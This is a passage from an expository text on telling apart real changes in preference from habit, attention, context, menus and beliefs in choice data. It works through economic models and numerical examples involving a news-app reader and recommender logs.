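Aguirregabiria and colleagues credit Chamberlain, and Honoré and Kyriazidou, with showing that fixed-effects methods like this can identify $\beta$ when people don't plan ahead. Honoré and Kyriazidou's version also allows for changing circumstances such as prices. With four observations, however, it compares only people whose circumstances were the same or nearly the same in the last two, so the model can't include a variable that always rises with time. The momentary shocks to choice must follow the logistic distribution, and everyone must have the same $\beta$. The method doesn't reveal how tastes are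 distributed, so predicting how many people would open sport under a new policy requires further assumptions.

Aguirregabiria and colleagues extended the approach to people who do plan ahead. If the last choice is the only past choice that affects the next one, $\beta$ is still identifiable under the same conditions. If the time since a person last switched also matters, some of its effects are identifiable only for people who don't plan ahead.

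For changing preferences, the most serious restriction is that $\eta$ must stay fixed. In the two-state example, Ana has no habit, but her taste persists for a while, so news, news, sport, sport (NNSS) is 1.48 times as common as NSNS. The method would therefore estimate a habit of $\beta = 0.39$. Comparing SSNN with SNSN gives the same ratio, so it wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Do people stay with a brand because they bought it?

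Shoppers who have bought a brand before are more likely to buy it than those who haven't, but persistent tastes can explain this even if buying the brand doesn't change anyone's taste. Suppose a brand has 30% of the market. Between shopping trips, each shopper keeps the same taste with probability one half, and otherwise draws a new one from the market-wide distribution. Then 65% of the brand's buyers buy it again next time, compared with 15% of everyone else. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, note that this pattern matches a classical definition of brand loyalty in marketing.

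Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010), in *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, tested whether households' tastes could explain inertia in brand choice. The working paper version describes the data as purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Inertia remained after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste between households, and they concluded that taste shocks persisting from one purchase to the next did not explain it either. They therefore judged that inertia arises at least partly because past purchases affect later ones.

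Researchers can test whether a model controls adequately for permanent differences in taste by shuffling the order of each household's purchases and fitting the model again. Shuffling removes any effect of one purchase on the next but leaves permanent tastes unchanged, so any inertia that remains in the estimates reflects permanent tastes the model failed to control for. Passing this test does not rule out drifting tastes, because shuffling also removes the patterns they create in the order of purchases.

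When tastes drift, price promotions can help show whether past purchases change them or only reveal them. Suppose a chain discounts a brand for one week in a random half of its stores, and 20 extra shoppers in every 100 buy it there. If buying the brand once makes those shoppers 10 percentage points more likely to buy it again, 2 more shoppers in every 100 will buy it the following week than in the other stores. If purchases only reveal tastes, the promotion will not raise the following week's sales. This comparison needs an exclusion restriction, which means that last week's price must affect this week's purchases only by changing which brand people bought last week. The restriction fails if shoppers stocked up during the promotion, as they might with margarine, which keeps for weeks.

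Dubé and colleagues then compared three reasons why purchases might affect later ones. Buying a brand might change people's preferences and make them loyal to it. People might keep buying it because looking for alternatives takes effort. Or they might learn from experience how good it is. The data were consistent with loyalty, but not with search or learning. This is good evidence that ordinary choices can change preferences, though margarine and orange juice are familiar, frequent purchases, and the result may not carry over to choices where there is more to discover. Dubé and colleagues point out that the reason also matters to firms, because each creates different incentives for setting prices.

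### What earlier menus reveal

In the version of dynamic random utility that Frick and colleagues study, a person's utility $U_t$ evolves by itself, and choices have no effect on it. If a person chose $x$ from menu $A$ in the first period, the chance that they choose $y$ from menu $B$ in the second is

$$P(y \text{ from } B \mid x \text{ from } A) = P\big(U_2 \text{ is highest at } y \text{ in } B \;\big|\; U_1 \text{ is highest at } x \text{ in } A\big).$$

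Past choices matter here only because of what they reveal, so two histories that reveal the same thing must lead to the same behaviour. Frick and colleagues turn this into a test and illustrate it with two shops that sell milk. Customers' preferences follow the same process at both shops. In the first week, both shops sell a non-organic brand and an organic one, and the second shop also sells another organic brand. That week, 80% of customers at each shop buy the non-organic milk. In the second week, both shops sell only the original two brands.

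Offering the extra organic brand in one shop took no customers away from the non-organic milk, so nobody who bought non-organic milk in the two-brand shop would have preferred the extra brand. First-week purchases of non-organic milk therefore reveal the same preferences in both shops, and the two groups of buyers must behave in the same way in the second week. If they don't, the model is wrong. It would fail, for example, if merely seeing the extra organic brand made people like organic milk more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect.

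The test detects the influence of options people did not choose, but not of those they did. Suppose buying non-organic milk creates a taste for it. The same kinds of people bought it in both shops, and the purchase changed them in the same way, so buyers from the two shops still behave alike in the second week. Data can therefore pass this test even if habits are strong.

Earlier choices can also determine later menus, so people who face different menus may have different preferences. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents choose between two schools. The first offers three kinds of after-school care, and the second offers two of those three. A private centre, available at both, attracts 30% of parents at the first school but only 20% at the second. This may be because different kinds of parents chose each school. If the parents were alike, the figures would look irrational, because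 an extra option should never make an existing one more popular. If the first school allocates places by lottery, the analyst can look at parents who applied there and lost. Their choices at the second school show what the first school's parents would have done with only two options. The model also predicts that these choices won't depend on the lottery odds, which an experimenter can test by varying them.

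In *Consumption Dependent Random Utility*, Turansick (2025) allows choices to affect preferences. In the first of two periods, each person chooses according to their ranking of the options. The probability of each second-period ranking then depends on both the first ranking and that choice.

Two of Turansick's examples show why this is hard to detect. In the first, people form perfect habits. Half of them start with the option $x$ and half with $y$, and whatever they choose becomes their favourite. In the second, half the people live in a city where it always rains and prefer rain coats, while the other half live where it never rains and prefer T-shirts. If $x$ is a rain coat and $y$ a T-shirt, both stories give the same table when both options are available both times:

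| First choice | Then rain coat | Then T-shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Rain coat | 50% | 0% |
| T-shirt | 0% | 50% |

The habit and weather stories also lead to the same choices if only rain coats are available the second time, but they lead to different choices if the first menu is restricted instead. If everyone had to take a rain coat the first time and could choose freely the second time, everyone would choose a rain coat again in the habit story, but only half would in the weather story.

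In general, if preferences evolve independently of past choices, the share of people who choose each option in the second period can't depend on the first menu. This follows from Kashaev and Aguiar's exclusion restriction on menus. Habits violate this restriction because the first menu affects the first choice, which affects later tastes.

Turansick also asks when choices alone could explain everything that carries over from one period to the next. In that case, two people who made the same first choice must have the same chances in the second period, whatever else was on their first menus:

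$$P(y \text{ from } B \mid x \text{ from } A) = P(y \text{ from } B \mid x \text{ from } A').$$

Turansick calls this choice set independence. To see how it can fail, suppose half of a population ranks sport above news above weather, the other half has the reverse ranking, and nobody's ranking ever changes. If the first menu is sport and news, the people who choose news are those who rank sport last. If the first menu is news and weather, they are those who rank sport first. If both groups are then offered sport and news, the first always chooses news and the second always chooses sport. Choosing news can't have had both effects, so the two groups must have differed before they chose.

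Turansick proves that pure choice dependence fits the data exactly when three conditions hold. The first is choice set independence, and the second is that people's first choices don't depend on the second menu. The third, complete monotonicity, extends the rule that adding options should never make an existing pair of choices more common. It also rules out some effects of options that nobody chose. Suppose people resist cake the first time they see it but always give in the second time. Cake on the first menu then changes what they do in the second period, even though they didn't eat any. Complete monotonicity excludes this pattern, just as the milk test of Frick and colleagues excludes mere exposure.

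These tests compare people who faced different menus for reasons unrelated to their tastes. A recommender's logs rarely meet this condition. If a group has both habits and lasting differences in taste, choice set independence will usually fail, but the failure doesn't show how much each contributes.

Planning can also look like a changing preference. Turansick describes someone with a fixed preference over pairs of choices, who wants one each of $x$ and $y$ over two periods, preferably $x$ first. When both options are available both times, this person chooses $x$ and then $y$, as if they had grown tired of $x$. If they know that only $x$ will be available the second time, they choose $y$ first, which reveals that they are planning. Turansick proves that if a planner's first choices never depend on the second menu, perhaps because the planner doesn't know it in advance, the planner's behaviour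 also fits the model in which people don't plan and their preferences respond to past choices.

### Preferences that respond to what choices reveal

Choices might also change preferences through the information they give to others. *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) models preferences that respond to a distribution inferred from behaviour. Let $Y_t$ be an observable process, such as a record of trades, and $\mu_t$ the distribution of the preference state $\theta_t$ given everything observed so far. Both the value of an option and the way $\theta_t$ changes depend on $\theta_t$ and $\mu_t$. In Pramanik's example, investors watch other people's trades, infer the mood of the market and become more or less willing to take risks, which affects their own trades.

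Pramanik proves that if choice data show this feedback, no dynamic random utility model can produce them. The theorem assumes that some menu would expose every relevant difference in preferences. If the theorem applied to ordinary records of choices, an analyst could use it to prove that preferences were responding to behaviour rather than evolving by themselves.

Detecting feedback from past choices requires much richer data. Let $C(z \mid \nu, \mu)$ be the share of people who would choose $z$ if the true distribution of preferences were $\nu$ and people responded to an inferred distribution $\mu$. One form of feedback exists if changing $\mu$ while holding $\nu$ fixed alters this share. The other exists if changing the path of inferred distributions alters people's later preferences, and so their later choices. Pramanik notes that $\nu$ and $\mu$ are equal on every path the model follows.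 The observed choices therefore give only $C(z \mid \mu, \mu)$ and never include the separate variation that defines feedback.

Suppose the share of investors who choose a risky asset rises from 40% to 60% after a month of heavy trading. They may have responded to the mood they inferred from the trades, or their appetite for risk may have risen for unrelated reasons. If everyone faces the same menus, an unrestricted process of changing preferences can reproduce any distribution of choices, including this one. An experiment that gave randomly chosen investors false reports of the market's mood would be more informative, because it would change what they inferred without first changing the distribution of preferences.

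### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have studied the effect of choice on preference since Jack Brehm's free-choice experiment of 1956. Participants rated several household products, chose one of two to keep, and rated the products again. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance: giving up an attractive product is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by deciding they never liked it much.

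Chen and Risen argued in 2010 that this pattern would appear even if choosing did not change preferences. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a product, and their choice gives more information about how much they like it. Frick and colleagues describe the dispute as another example of the distinction between choices that shape later preferences and choices that reveal them.

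For example, suppose a person's true liking for each product is either 4 or 6, with equal chances, and each rating is randomly one point too high or too low. The experimenter picks two products the person rated 5. Each could be a 4 that the person overrated or a 6 that they underrated. The person then chooses the product they truly like more, or picks at random if they like both equally.

| True liking for the two products | Probability | Chosen | Rejected |
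|---|---|---|---|
| Both 6 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| One 6, one 4 | 50% | 6 | 4 |
| Both 4 | 25% | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The errors in the second ratings average zero, so the chosen product averages 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. Both were first rated 5, so the ratings have moved one point apart even though nobody's liking for any product has changed.

To correct for this, an experimenter can ask a second group to rate the products twice before choosing. In the example, the products they go on to choose also average 5.5 in the second ratings, and those they go on to reject average 4.5. Choosing can't have caused this 1-point gap, because it came after both ratings. If the gap is 1.4 points for people who chose between the two ratings, the extra 0.4 points is an estimate of the effect of choosing. This assumes that a choice reveals as much about the second rating when made after it as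 when made before it. A passing mood that affected both the second rating and a choice made straight after it would widen the second group's gap and hide some of the real effect.

Another solution is to make the choice uninformative. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations that they couldn't consciously see, so their choices could not reflect their tastes. They still rated the destinations they thought they had chosen more highly afterwards. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, limited to experiments designed to avoid Chen and Risen's problem, concluded that choosing does change preferences. Chen and Risen were right that the original design could not show an effect, but the effect appears to be real. A model in which choices only reveal preferences is too simple, at least for choices between options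 people like about equally.

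## Did the preference change, or the options and the context?

In January, 30% of the stories Ana opens are about sport and the rest are news. By June, sport makes up 60%. If the share of sports stories on her screen has also risen from 30% to 60%, her taste may not have changed.

To see why, suppose we apply the logit model to each story on her screen separately. Every extra sports story adds its own chance of a click, so her overall chance of choosing sport depends on the number of sports stories as well as on how much she values them. If $m$ is sport's share of the slate and $g$ is the gap in value between a sports story and a news story, then

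$$P(\text{sport}) = \frac{m\,e^{g}}{m\,e^{g} + (1-m)}, \qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = g + \ln\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

Carroll and colleagues use this rule in their simulations, where the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the slate times the exponential of its value. If Ana likes the two subjects equally, then $g = 0$ and $P = m$, so her clicks follow the proportions of the slate. An analyst who assumes an even slate sets the last term to zero. They would calculate a gap of −0.85 in January and 0.41 in June, and wrongly conclude that her taste had shifted towards sport by about 1.25, with more confidence the longer the log.

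### When the analyst knows the menu

An analyst who has the slates can subtract the last term and find that $g$ stayed at zero. This correction assumes that each extra sports story attracts clicks of its own. But Ana might decide which subject she wants before she looks for a story, in which case the number of sports stories would hardly matter. We can allow for both possibilities by giving the slate a weight $w$:

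$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = g + w\ln\frac{m}{1-m}.$$

If $w = 1$, Ana's taste did not change. If $w = 0.5$, it shifted towards sport by 0.63, and if $w = 0$, by 1.25. All three versions fit both months exactly. To estimate $w$, the analyst needs the slate to vary while her taste stays the same.

Carroll and colleagues think it is almost necessary to assume a known choice model, because learning one together with unknown preference dynamics seems too difficult. In their simulations, a wrong choice model predicted new choices less accurately, so they suggest using prediction errors to improve the model. Prediction errors would not help here, because all three values of $w$ predict the same clicks on the slates Ana saw.

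### When the analyst doesn't know what the person noticed

People often overlook some of their options. Economists call the options a person compares their consideration set. Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive.

Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a person who has a fixed ranking, notices each option $a$ independently with probability $\gamma(a)$, and picks the best option they notice. The person therefore chooses $a$ when they notice it and overlook everything they like better:

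$$P(a) = \gamma(a)\prod_{b \text{ better than } a}\big(1-\gamma(b)\big).$$

If they notice nothing, they choose nothing. Suppose Ana's choices look like this:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Opens sport | 16% | 80% |
| Opens news | 80% | 16% |
| Opens neither | 4% | 4% |

If she notices each subject 80% of the time in both months, she must have preferred news in January and sport in June. But she may have preferred sport all along and noticed it only 16% of the time in January, perhaps because the app put it at the bottom of the screen, while noticing news 95% of the time. She would then have opened news so often because she overlooked sport, but her choices would look the same as if she disliked it.

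Removing news from the January menu would distinguish these explanations. If Ana preferred news, she would open sport 80% of the time, because news had been taking clicks from sport. If she preferred sport, she would still open it 16% of the time, because news had been taking none of its clicks.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices from every possible menu determine both the ranking of the options and the probability of noticing each one. They assume that this probability doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. If it can vary freely between menus, their model fits any choice frequencies. The ranking and the probabilities must also stay the same while the analyst collects the data. To detect a change between January and June, the app would therefore have to vary the menu within each month.

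Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, make a weaker assumption about attention: removing an option that a person had overlooked doesn't change what else they notice. Suppose Ana picks sport from a menu of sport, news and weather. From pairs, she picks sport over news, news over weather, and weather over sport. Two explanations are:

- She likes weather best, then sport, then news, but overlooks weather whenever news is on the screen.
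- She likes sport best, then news, then weather, but overlooks sport when the only alternative is weather.

Both explanations imply that she prefers sport to news, and Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that every explanation of this kind must. When news is removed from the menu of three, her choice switches from sport to weather. She must have noticed news, or removing it would have made no difference, and she chose sport over it.

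This method can recover part of a stable preference from choices that look inconsistent. But if Ana's choices are perfectly consistent, it reveals nothing about her preference, because she may have noticed only the options she chose. The method also works only if her preference stays the same across menus. If she chose from the menu of three in January and from just sport and weather in June, a change in taste could also explain the switch.

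People can also notice an option but overlook one of its features. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) tested this in an experiment that fixed the value of each feature for the participants. Participants reacted much more strongly to some features than to others. Telling them the value of a desirable feature greatly increased their attention to that feature, even when they already knew its value. A reminder can therefore change how strongly people respond to a feature without changing what they want.

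### Using prices to separate attention from taste

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) showed in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* how to separate attention from taste without removing options from the menu. In standard choice models where people consider every option, a £1 rise in the price of A affects demand for B exactly as much as a £1 rise in the price of B affects demand for A. If prices also affect what people notice, these responses can differ.

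Suppose everyone has an insurance plan that renews automatically. Most people don't look at alternatives, but some start looking when their own plan becomes more expensive. Let $\mu$ be the share of people who look, $p_0$ and $s_0$ the price and market share of the default plan, and $p_j$ and $s_j$ those of a rival plan. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial p_0} = \frac{1}{s_j}\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right).$$

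For example, suppose the rival has 10% of the market. A £1 rise in the default's price adds 0.3 percentage points to the rival's share, while a £1 rise in the rival's price adds only 0.1 points to the default's. Taste alone would make these responses equal, so the extra 0.2 points must come from people who have started to look. That is 2% of the rival's share, so the number of people looking grows by 2% for each extra pound. To calculate how many people look in total, the analyst needs another assumption, such as that everyone would look if the default became expensive enough.

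Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested a related model, in which people notice each product separately, on 149 Yale students. Each student made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products, with random prices. More expensive products were more likely to appear, so ignoring which products had appeared made the students seem less sensitive to price. The estimated effect of price on value was −0.05 per dollar when the researchers ignored this information and −0.17 when they used it. Their method, which used only the choices and prices, gave estimates of −0.16 and −0.20, depending on how they fitted the model.

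The same experiment shows how a missing option can look like a disliked one. When the analysis ignored the menus, one rarely shown product seemed far less attractive than the comparison product (a difference in value of −1.41 at equal prices). When the analysis used the actual menus, the difference was +0.37, so the students preferred the rarely shown product. The attention model's estimate was also positive, but much less certain. This result is good evidence that the method can work, although the researchers generated the menus by the same kind of rule that their model assumed.

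They also applied their approach to Medicare Part D, which provides prescription drug insurance to elderly Americans. About 94% of people in the sample kept the previous year's plan. A model that assumed everyone considered every plan needed a switching cost of $1,224 to explain this. When the model allowed for inattention, the estimated switching cost fell to $287, and an estimated 15% of people considered any alternative in a given year. Much of what looked like attachment to a plan was therefore probably a failure to look at others, though nobody recorded which plans people considered.

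The method relies on responses being symmetric when people consider every option. *Integrability and Identification in Multinomial Choice Models* (2019) proves that this symmetry requires income to have no effect on choices. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) gives an example in which people consider every option but an income effect makes their responses asymmetric, which an analyst could mistake for inattention. Symmetric responses don't prove full attention either, because people may overlook options for reasons unrelated to price.

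Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also assume that unobserved influences on attention are unrelated to taste. This assumption would fail if sports fans were quicker to notice sports stories. *Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025) allows unobserved differences between households to affect both attention and choice, but it requires data on individual households and assumes that utility is linear.

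For a free news app, the analyst would need a substitute for price, such as the length of the advert before each story. The substitute would have to put people off equally whatever the story was about.

### What can we learn if attention may follow any pattern?

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) assumes only that each person considers at least some minimum number of options. Those options can depend on the person's tastes in any way. Many combinations of tastes and considered options fit the same data, so the result is usually a range of possible preferences.

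Suppose Ana always notices at least two of sport, news and weather. She opens news in January and sport in June. Her ranking could have stayed the same if she likes weather least and overlooked sport in January and news in June. But if she opens weather in July, no fixed ranking can explain all three choices, because she would never pick her least favourite option when she had noticed a better one. If we rule out mistakes and changes in context, her preference must have changed. Without the minimum of two, a fixed ranking could explain all three choices, because she might have noticed only one option each time.

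Barseghyan and colleagues learned more by also assuming a particular form of utility. They studied how households chose the deductible on their car insurance, which is the amount they pay toward a claim before the insurer contributes. A model with low levels of risk aversion could explain the data, and at least a quarter of households were effectively neutral about risk. But for the model to explain their choices, over three quarters of households must have chosen from a limited set of deductibles. Some may have ignored certain deductibles, while others may never have received a quote for them.

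### When the analyst doesn't know the menu

With no information about the slates, any taste gap can fit Ana's clicks, because some slate share will always make up the difference. Knowing limits on the slate share narrows the possibilities. Suppose $w = 1$ and sport's share was between 40% and 60% in both months. The rise in clicks from 30% to 60% then means that her taste shifted towards sport by between 0.44 and 2.06. If the share could have been anywhere between 30% and 70%, the range is −0.44 to 2.95, so we can't tell which direction her taste moved.

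A log of recommendations may not be enough to tell whether a person's preference changed or their options did. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, analysed six months of data from a mobile news app, including 17,512 clicks and 95,143 recommended items. The app recorded the lists it generated, but not whether each item appeared on a user's screen. Where a list was available for the day of a click, it contained the clicked article only 11.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for a baseline drawn from that day's pool of candidates. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headlines, category pages, search and notifications. An analyst who assumed that users chose from the recommendation list would therefore be wrong about the options behind most clicks.

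The problem is worse when the app chooses menus from past behaviour. Suppose Ana likes sport and news equally, and the app fills 60% of her next menu with sport after she opens a sports story but only 30% after she opens a news story. Her chance of opening a sports story is then 60% after sport and 30% after news. An analyst who can't see the menus can't distinguish this from a habit that adds 1.25 to the appeal of sport.

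This selection need not bias the estimates if the analyst has the slates and knows the choice model, and the app used only past slates and clicks that the analyst can also see. But if the app also used a clue to her taste that the analyst can't see, such as how long she spent reading each story, the slates contain information about her taste that the analyst will miss.

Varying the menu at random avoids this problem. Suppose the app tosses a coin each week to set sport's share of the menu at 30% or 60%, and records the result. Comparing 30% weeks with 60% weeks in the same month shows how much the menu affects Ana's clicks. If her clicks differ between January and June weeks with the same share, something else has changed, though that could still be her attention or the circumstances in which she reads rather than her preference.

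### When does a preference that depends on context count as changed?

Suppose Ana opens sport 27% of the time at her desk and 88% of the time on the train. In January she does 10% of her reading on the train, and in June she does 80% of it there. Her overall share of sport rises from 33% to 76%, although she opens it at the same rate in each place.

Under one natural convention, her preference has changed only if she would now choose differently in the same context. Her preference is then a rule that gives a taste gap for each context, such as −1 at her desk and +2 on the train. The rule changes if her gap at the desk rises to +1, but not if she just takes the train more often.

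This convention depends on what counts as context. If the date counts, no preference can change, as with the dated utility function. If nothing counts, we have to say that Ana's preference changes every time she boards a train. A sensible compromise is to count only circumstances that can recur, such as the time of day, her device or the people around her, and to list them before looking at the choices.

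Some cases remain unclear. A bad mood that lasts an afternoon seems like context, but a low mood that lasts two years is harder to classify. Company can change the option itself, because reading politics in front of colleagues may also be a way to impress them. The right classification depends partly on the purpose. An app that chooses stories for Ana's commute has to predict what she likes on the train, whether we call that a preference or an effect of context. Someone who wants to know whether the app has changed her needs to compare her choices in the same context before and after she used it.

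Even when the context is recorded, comparing only choices made in the same context can hide a real change in preference. Suppose Ana likes to read sport on her tablet and news on her phone. As she comes to prefer sport, she uses the tablet for 75% of her reading instead of 25%. Sport still makes up 90% of what she reads on the tablet and 10% of what she reads on the phone, so an analyst who controls for device would find no change. But sport has risen from 30% to 70% of her overall reading, because the change in her taste led her to use the tablet more.

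### An unrecorded context can behave exactly like a preference state

In the two-state hidden Markov model, Ana's taste moves between state A, where she mostly opens sport, and state B, where she mostly opens news. Suppose instead that her taste gap is always −0.85, but she reads on the train in some weeks and at a desk in others, and being on the train adds about 3 to the appeal of sport. She keeps the same reading place from one week to the next with probability 0.9. She then opens sport 90% of the time in train weeks and 30% of the time in desk weeks, the same rates as in states A and B.

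If the two models have the same starting probabilities, they assign the same probability to every log, because they differ only in what we call the hidden state. Random menus don't help us tell them apart, because we can assume the train changes each option's value exactly as the change of taste would have. Only a context that persists can produce the same choices as a lasting preference, but many contexts persist, including a new job, an illness or a houseguest.

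Accurate forecasts are not enough to determine whether the preference changed or the options and context did. The recommender built by Wang and colleagues outperformed thirteen alternatives on all twelve of their ranking measures when conditions changed, but an equivalent model that separated stable from changing preferences differently would have performed just as well.

The timing of the changes is a better clue, because a state that begins at eight every weekday morning and ends at nine is more likely to be a commute than a change in taste. The most direct solution is to observe or change the context. Suppose the app paid a random group of people in state A to read at their desks for a week. Most would keep opening sport if the state reflected their taste, but sport would fall to 30% of what they opened if the state reflected being on the train.

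## Did the preference change, or what the person believed?

Ana may also have moved from politics to sport because she came to distrust the app's political coverage. Such a change in belief is hard to distinguish from a change in taste, because beliefs affect choices only in combination with how much a person values each outcome.

Suppose a coat is worth $a$ to Ana if it rains and costs her $b$ in inconvenience if it doesn't, and she thinks it will rain with probability $q$. Compared with leaving it at home, taking the coat is worth $qa - (1-q)b$. If she follows the logit rule, she chooses as follows:

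| Believed chance of rain | $a$ | $b$ | Value of taking the coat | Takes the coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |

Doubling the believed chance of rain has exactly the same effect on her choice as tripling the value of staying dry.

The same goes for her news. Suppose a reliable political story is worth 5 to her, an unreliable one is worth 0, and a sports story is worth 3. If she thought in January that 80% of political stories were reliable, a political story was worth 4 on average, and she opened sport 27% of the time. If she thinks in June that only 20% are reliable, a political story is worth 1 on average, and she opens sport 88% of the time. But she would also open sport 88% of the time if she still thought 80% were reliable and the value she places on a reliable one had fallen from 5 to 1.25.

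New information can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the app tells her that all its political stories are now reliable. She would go back to politics and open sport only 12% of the time if her belief had changed, but would still open sport 85% of the time if her taste had changed. This test assumes that she believes the app and that the message doesn't change her taste.

### Savage's separation of belief from value

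In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both beliefs and values from choices. He described each option as an act $f$, which gives a consequence $f(s)$ in each state of the world $s$. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency conditions, they choose as if maximising

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability they give to state $s$ and $u$ is the value of a consequence. (Savage used infinitely many states, so the sum was an integral.) The intuition comes from betting. If Ana would rather have £10 when it rains than £10 when it is dry, she presumably thinks rain is more likely.

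That conclusion requires £10 to be worth the same to her in both kinds of weather, an assumption called state-independent utility. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out what happens without it. Let $u_s$ be the person's values in state $s$, and take any other belief $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state a positive probability. Now define

$$\tilde u_s = \frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s.$$

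Then $\tilde\mu(s)\tilde u_s = \mu(s)u_s$ in every state, so every act has the same expected value as before and every choice stays the same.

The last two rows of the table differ in Ana's belief about rain as well as in the value of the coat. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, a bet could distinguish them. She would rather bet on rain if she gives it a 60% chance, and on dry weather if she gives rain a 30% chance. But if everything, including money, is worth twice as much to her when it rains and 4/7 as much when it is dry, she would bet on rain even if she gives it only a 30% chance, because $0.3 \times 2$ is more than $0.7 \times 4/7$. No choice between acts could then show that her belief was 0.3 rather than 0.6.

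Karni (2008) objects in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Savage's probabilities are unique only by convention. Savage's model assumes that an act with the same consequence in every state also has the same utility in every state, but the consistency conditions don't imply this. So even if a person has definite beliefs and meets all the conditions, their choices between acts can't confirm that Savage's probabilities are those beliefs. Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious but that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

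Tsakas gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about paying $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he doesn't. If money is worth the same to her either way, she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. If money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered and could enjoy it with her, the same choice implies that she thinks the chance is 75%. If it would be worth six times as much, she thinks the chance is 60%.

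Now suppose that a month later she is willing to pay up to $25,000. If we assume state-independent utility, her estimate of his chances of recovery has fallen from 90% to 75%. But her estimate may not have changed. Instead, the value of money to her if he stays paralysed may have tripled relative to its value if he recovers.

### Can choices expose the problem or solve it?

Sometimes choices show that the assumption of state-independent utility must be wrong. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a Mr Smith, who thinks his wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation. If she died, he would become more cautious, and a prize of $x$ would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him instead of $x$. Suppose he can bet on her death or on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she survives. With a prize of 100, the bet on her death is worth 5 and the other bet is worth 10.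 With a prize of 9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9. The event he seems to think more likely therefore depends on the size of the prize, which could not happen if his utility were state-independent.

But if every prize would be worth half as much to him after her death, his bets would be consistent. They would imply that she had a 33% chance of dying, even though he believed it was 50%. Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that ordinary choices can show whether some state-independent utility fits them, but not whether that utility is the true one.

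Baccelli argues that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices. For example, we could ask people what they would choose if the probabilities were different. Tsakas instead uses choices about a related event, which he calls a proxy. Suppose the husband has a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. She cares whether he recovers, but given that outcome, she doesn't care whether he had the drug. Bets on the drug that pay only if he recovers therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he had the drug if he recovers, however much she values money in that case. Bets that pay only if he doesn't recover work the same way.

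Suppose these bets reveal probabilities of 60% if he recovers and 20% if he doesn't. Her overall probability that he had the drug is 50%, so her probability $r$ that he recovers must satisfy

$$0.6r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.5,$$

which gives $r = 0.75$. By Bayes' rule, she thinks he has a 60% chance of recovery on the placebo ($0.4 \times 0.75 / 0.5$), which is what she believed before she heard of the trial. Her insurance choice then implies that money is worth six times as much to her if he recovers.

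Repeating this procedure over time would show whether her belief had changed. It replaces the assumption that she doesn't care about her husband's health with the much more plausible assumption that she doesn't care which pill he took. The new assumption would still fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects.

Tsakas's earlier paper aims only to find out whether someone's reported belief is too high or too low. Suppose a Democrat can win a prize by forecasting an election accurately. We then offer them a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives both the prize and a donation to the Democratic campaign on heads, and nothing on tails. The second gives the prize on heads and the donation on tails. The donation makes a Democratic win more likely, so someone who would enjoy the prize more after a win prefers the first toss. That person also had a reason to overstate the chance of a win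 in their forecast, because overstating it makes the prize more likely to come after a win.

### Discovering a taste or acquiring a new one

People can also be unsure of their own tastes. Ana may have liked sport all along and discovered this only in the spring.

Frick and colleagues compare these possibilities within their dynamic random utility framework. If Ana is learning about a fixed taste $\tilde u$, her utility at time $t$ is her best estimate of it given what she knows, $u_t = E[\tilde u \mid \mathcal F_t]$, where $\mathcal F_t$ is her information. These estimates form a martingale, which means that her expected future estimate equals her present one:

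$$E[u_{t+1} \mid \mathcal F_t] = u_t.$$

If she expected next month's experience to raise her estimate, she would already have reason to raise it today. Tastes need not follow this rule. For example, a football fan may know she will lose interest when the season ends.

The martingale property implies what Frick and colleagues call consumption inertia. If Ana is learning and chose sport when news was also available, there must be some chance that she will choose sport again when offered just those two. If all her possible future estimates favoured news, their average would favour news too, and she would not have chosen sport. So if everyone who chose sport over news later chooses news over sport, their tastes must have changed.

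This restriction is weak, because nearly everyone can switch. Suppose a group of readers slightly prefers sport to news, with an estimated gap in value of 0.1, because each of them might turn out to love sport. Next month, each reader's estimate will rise to 1.9 with probability 0.1 or fall to −0.1 with probability 0.9, which averages 0.1. So 90% of them switch to news, although nobody's taste has changed.

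The rule also applies only to pairs. Someone who doesn't know whether she likes politics best and economics worst, or the reverse, may choose sport as a safe option in the middle. Once she knows, she will never choose sport from all three.

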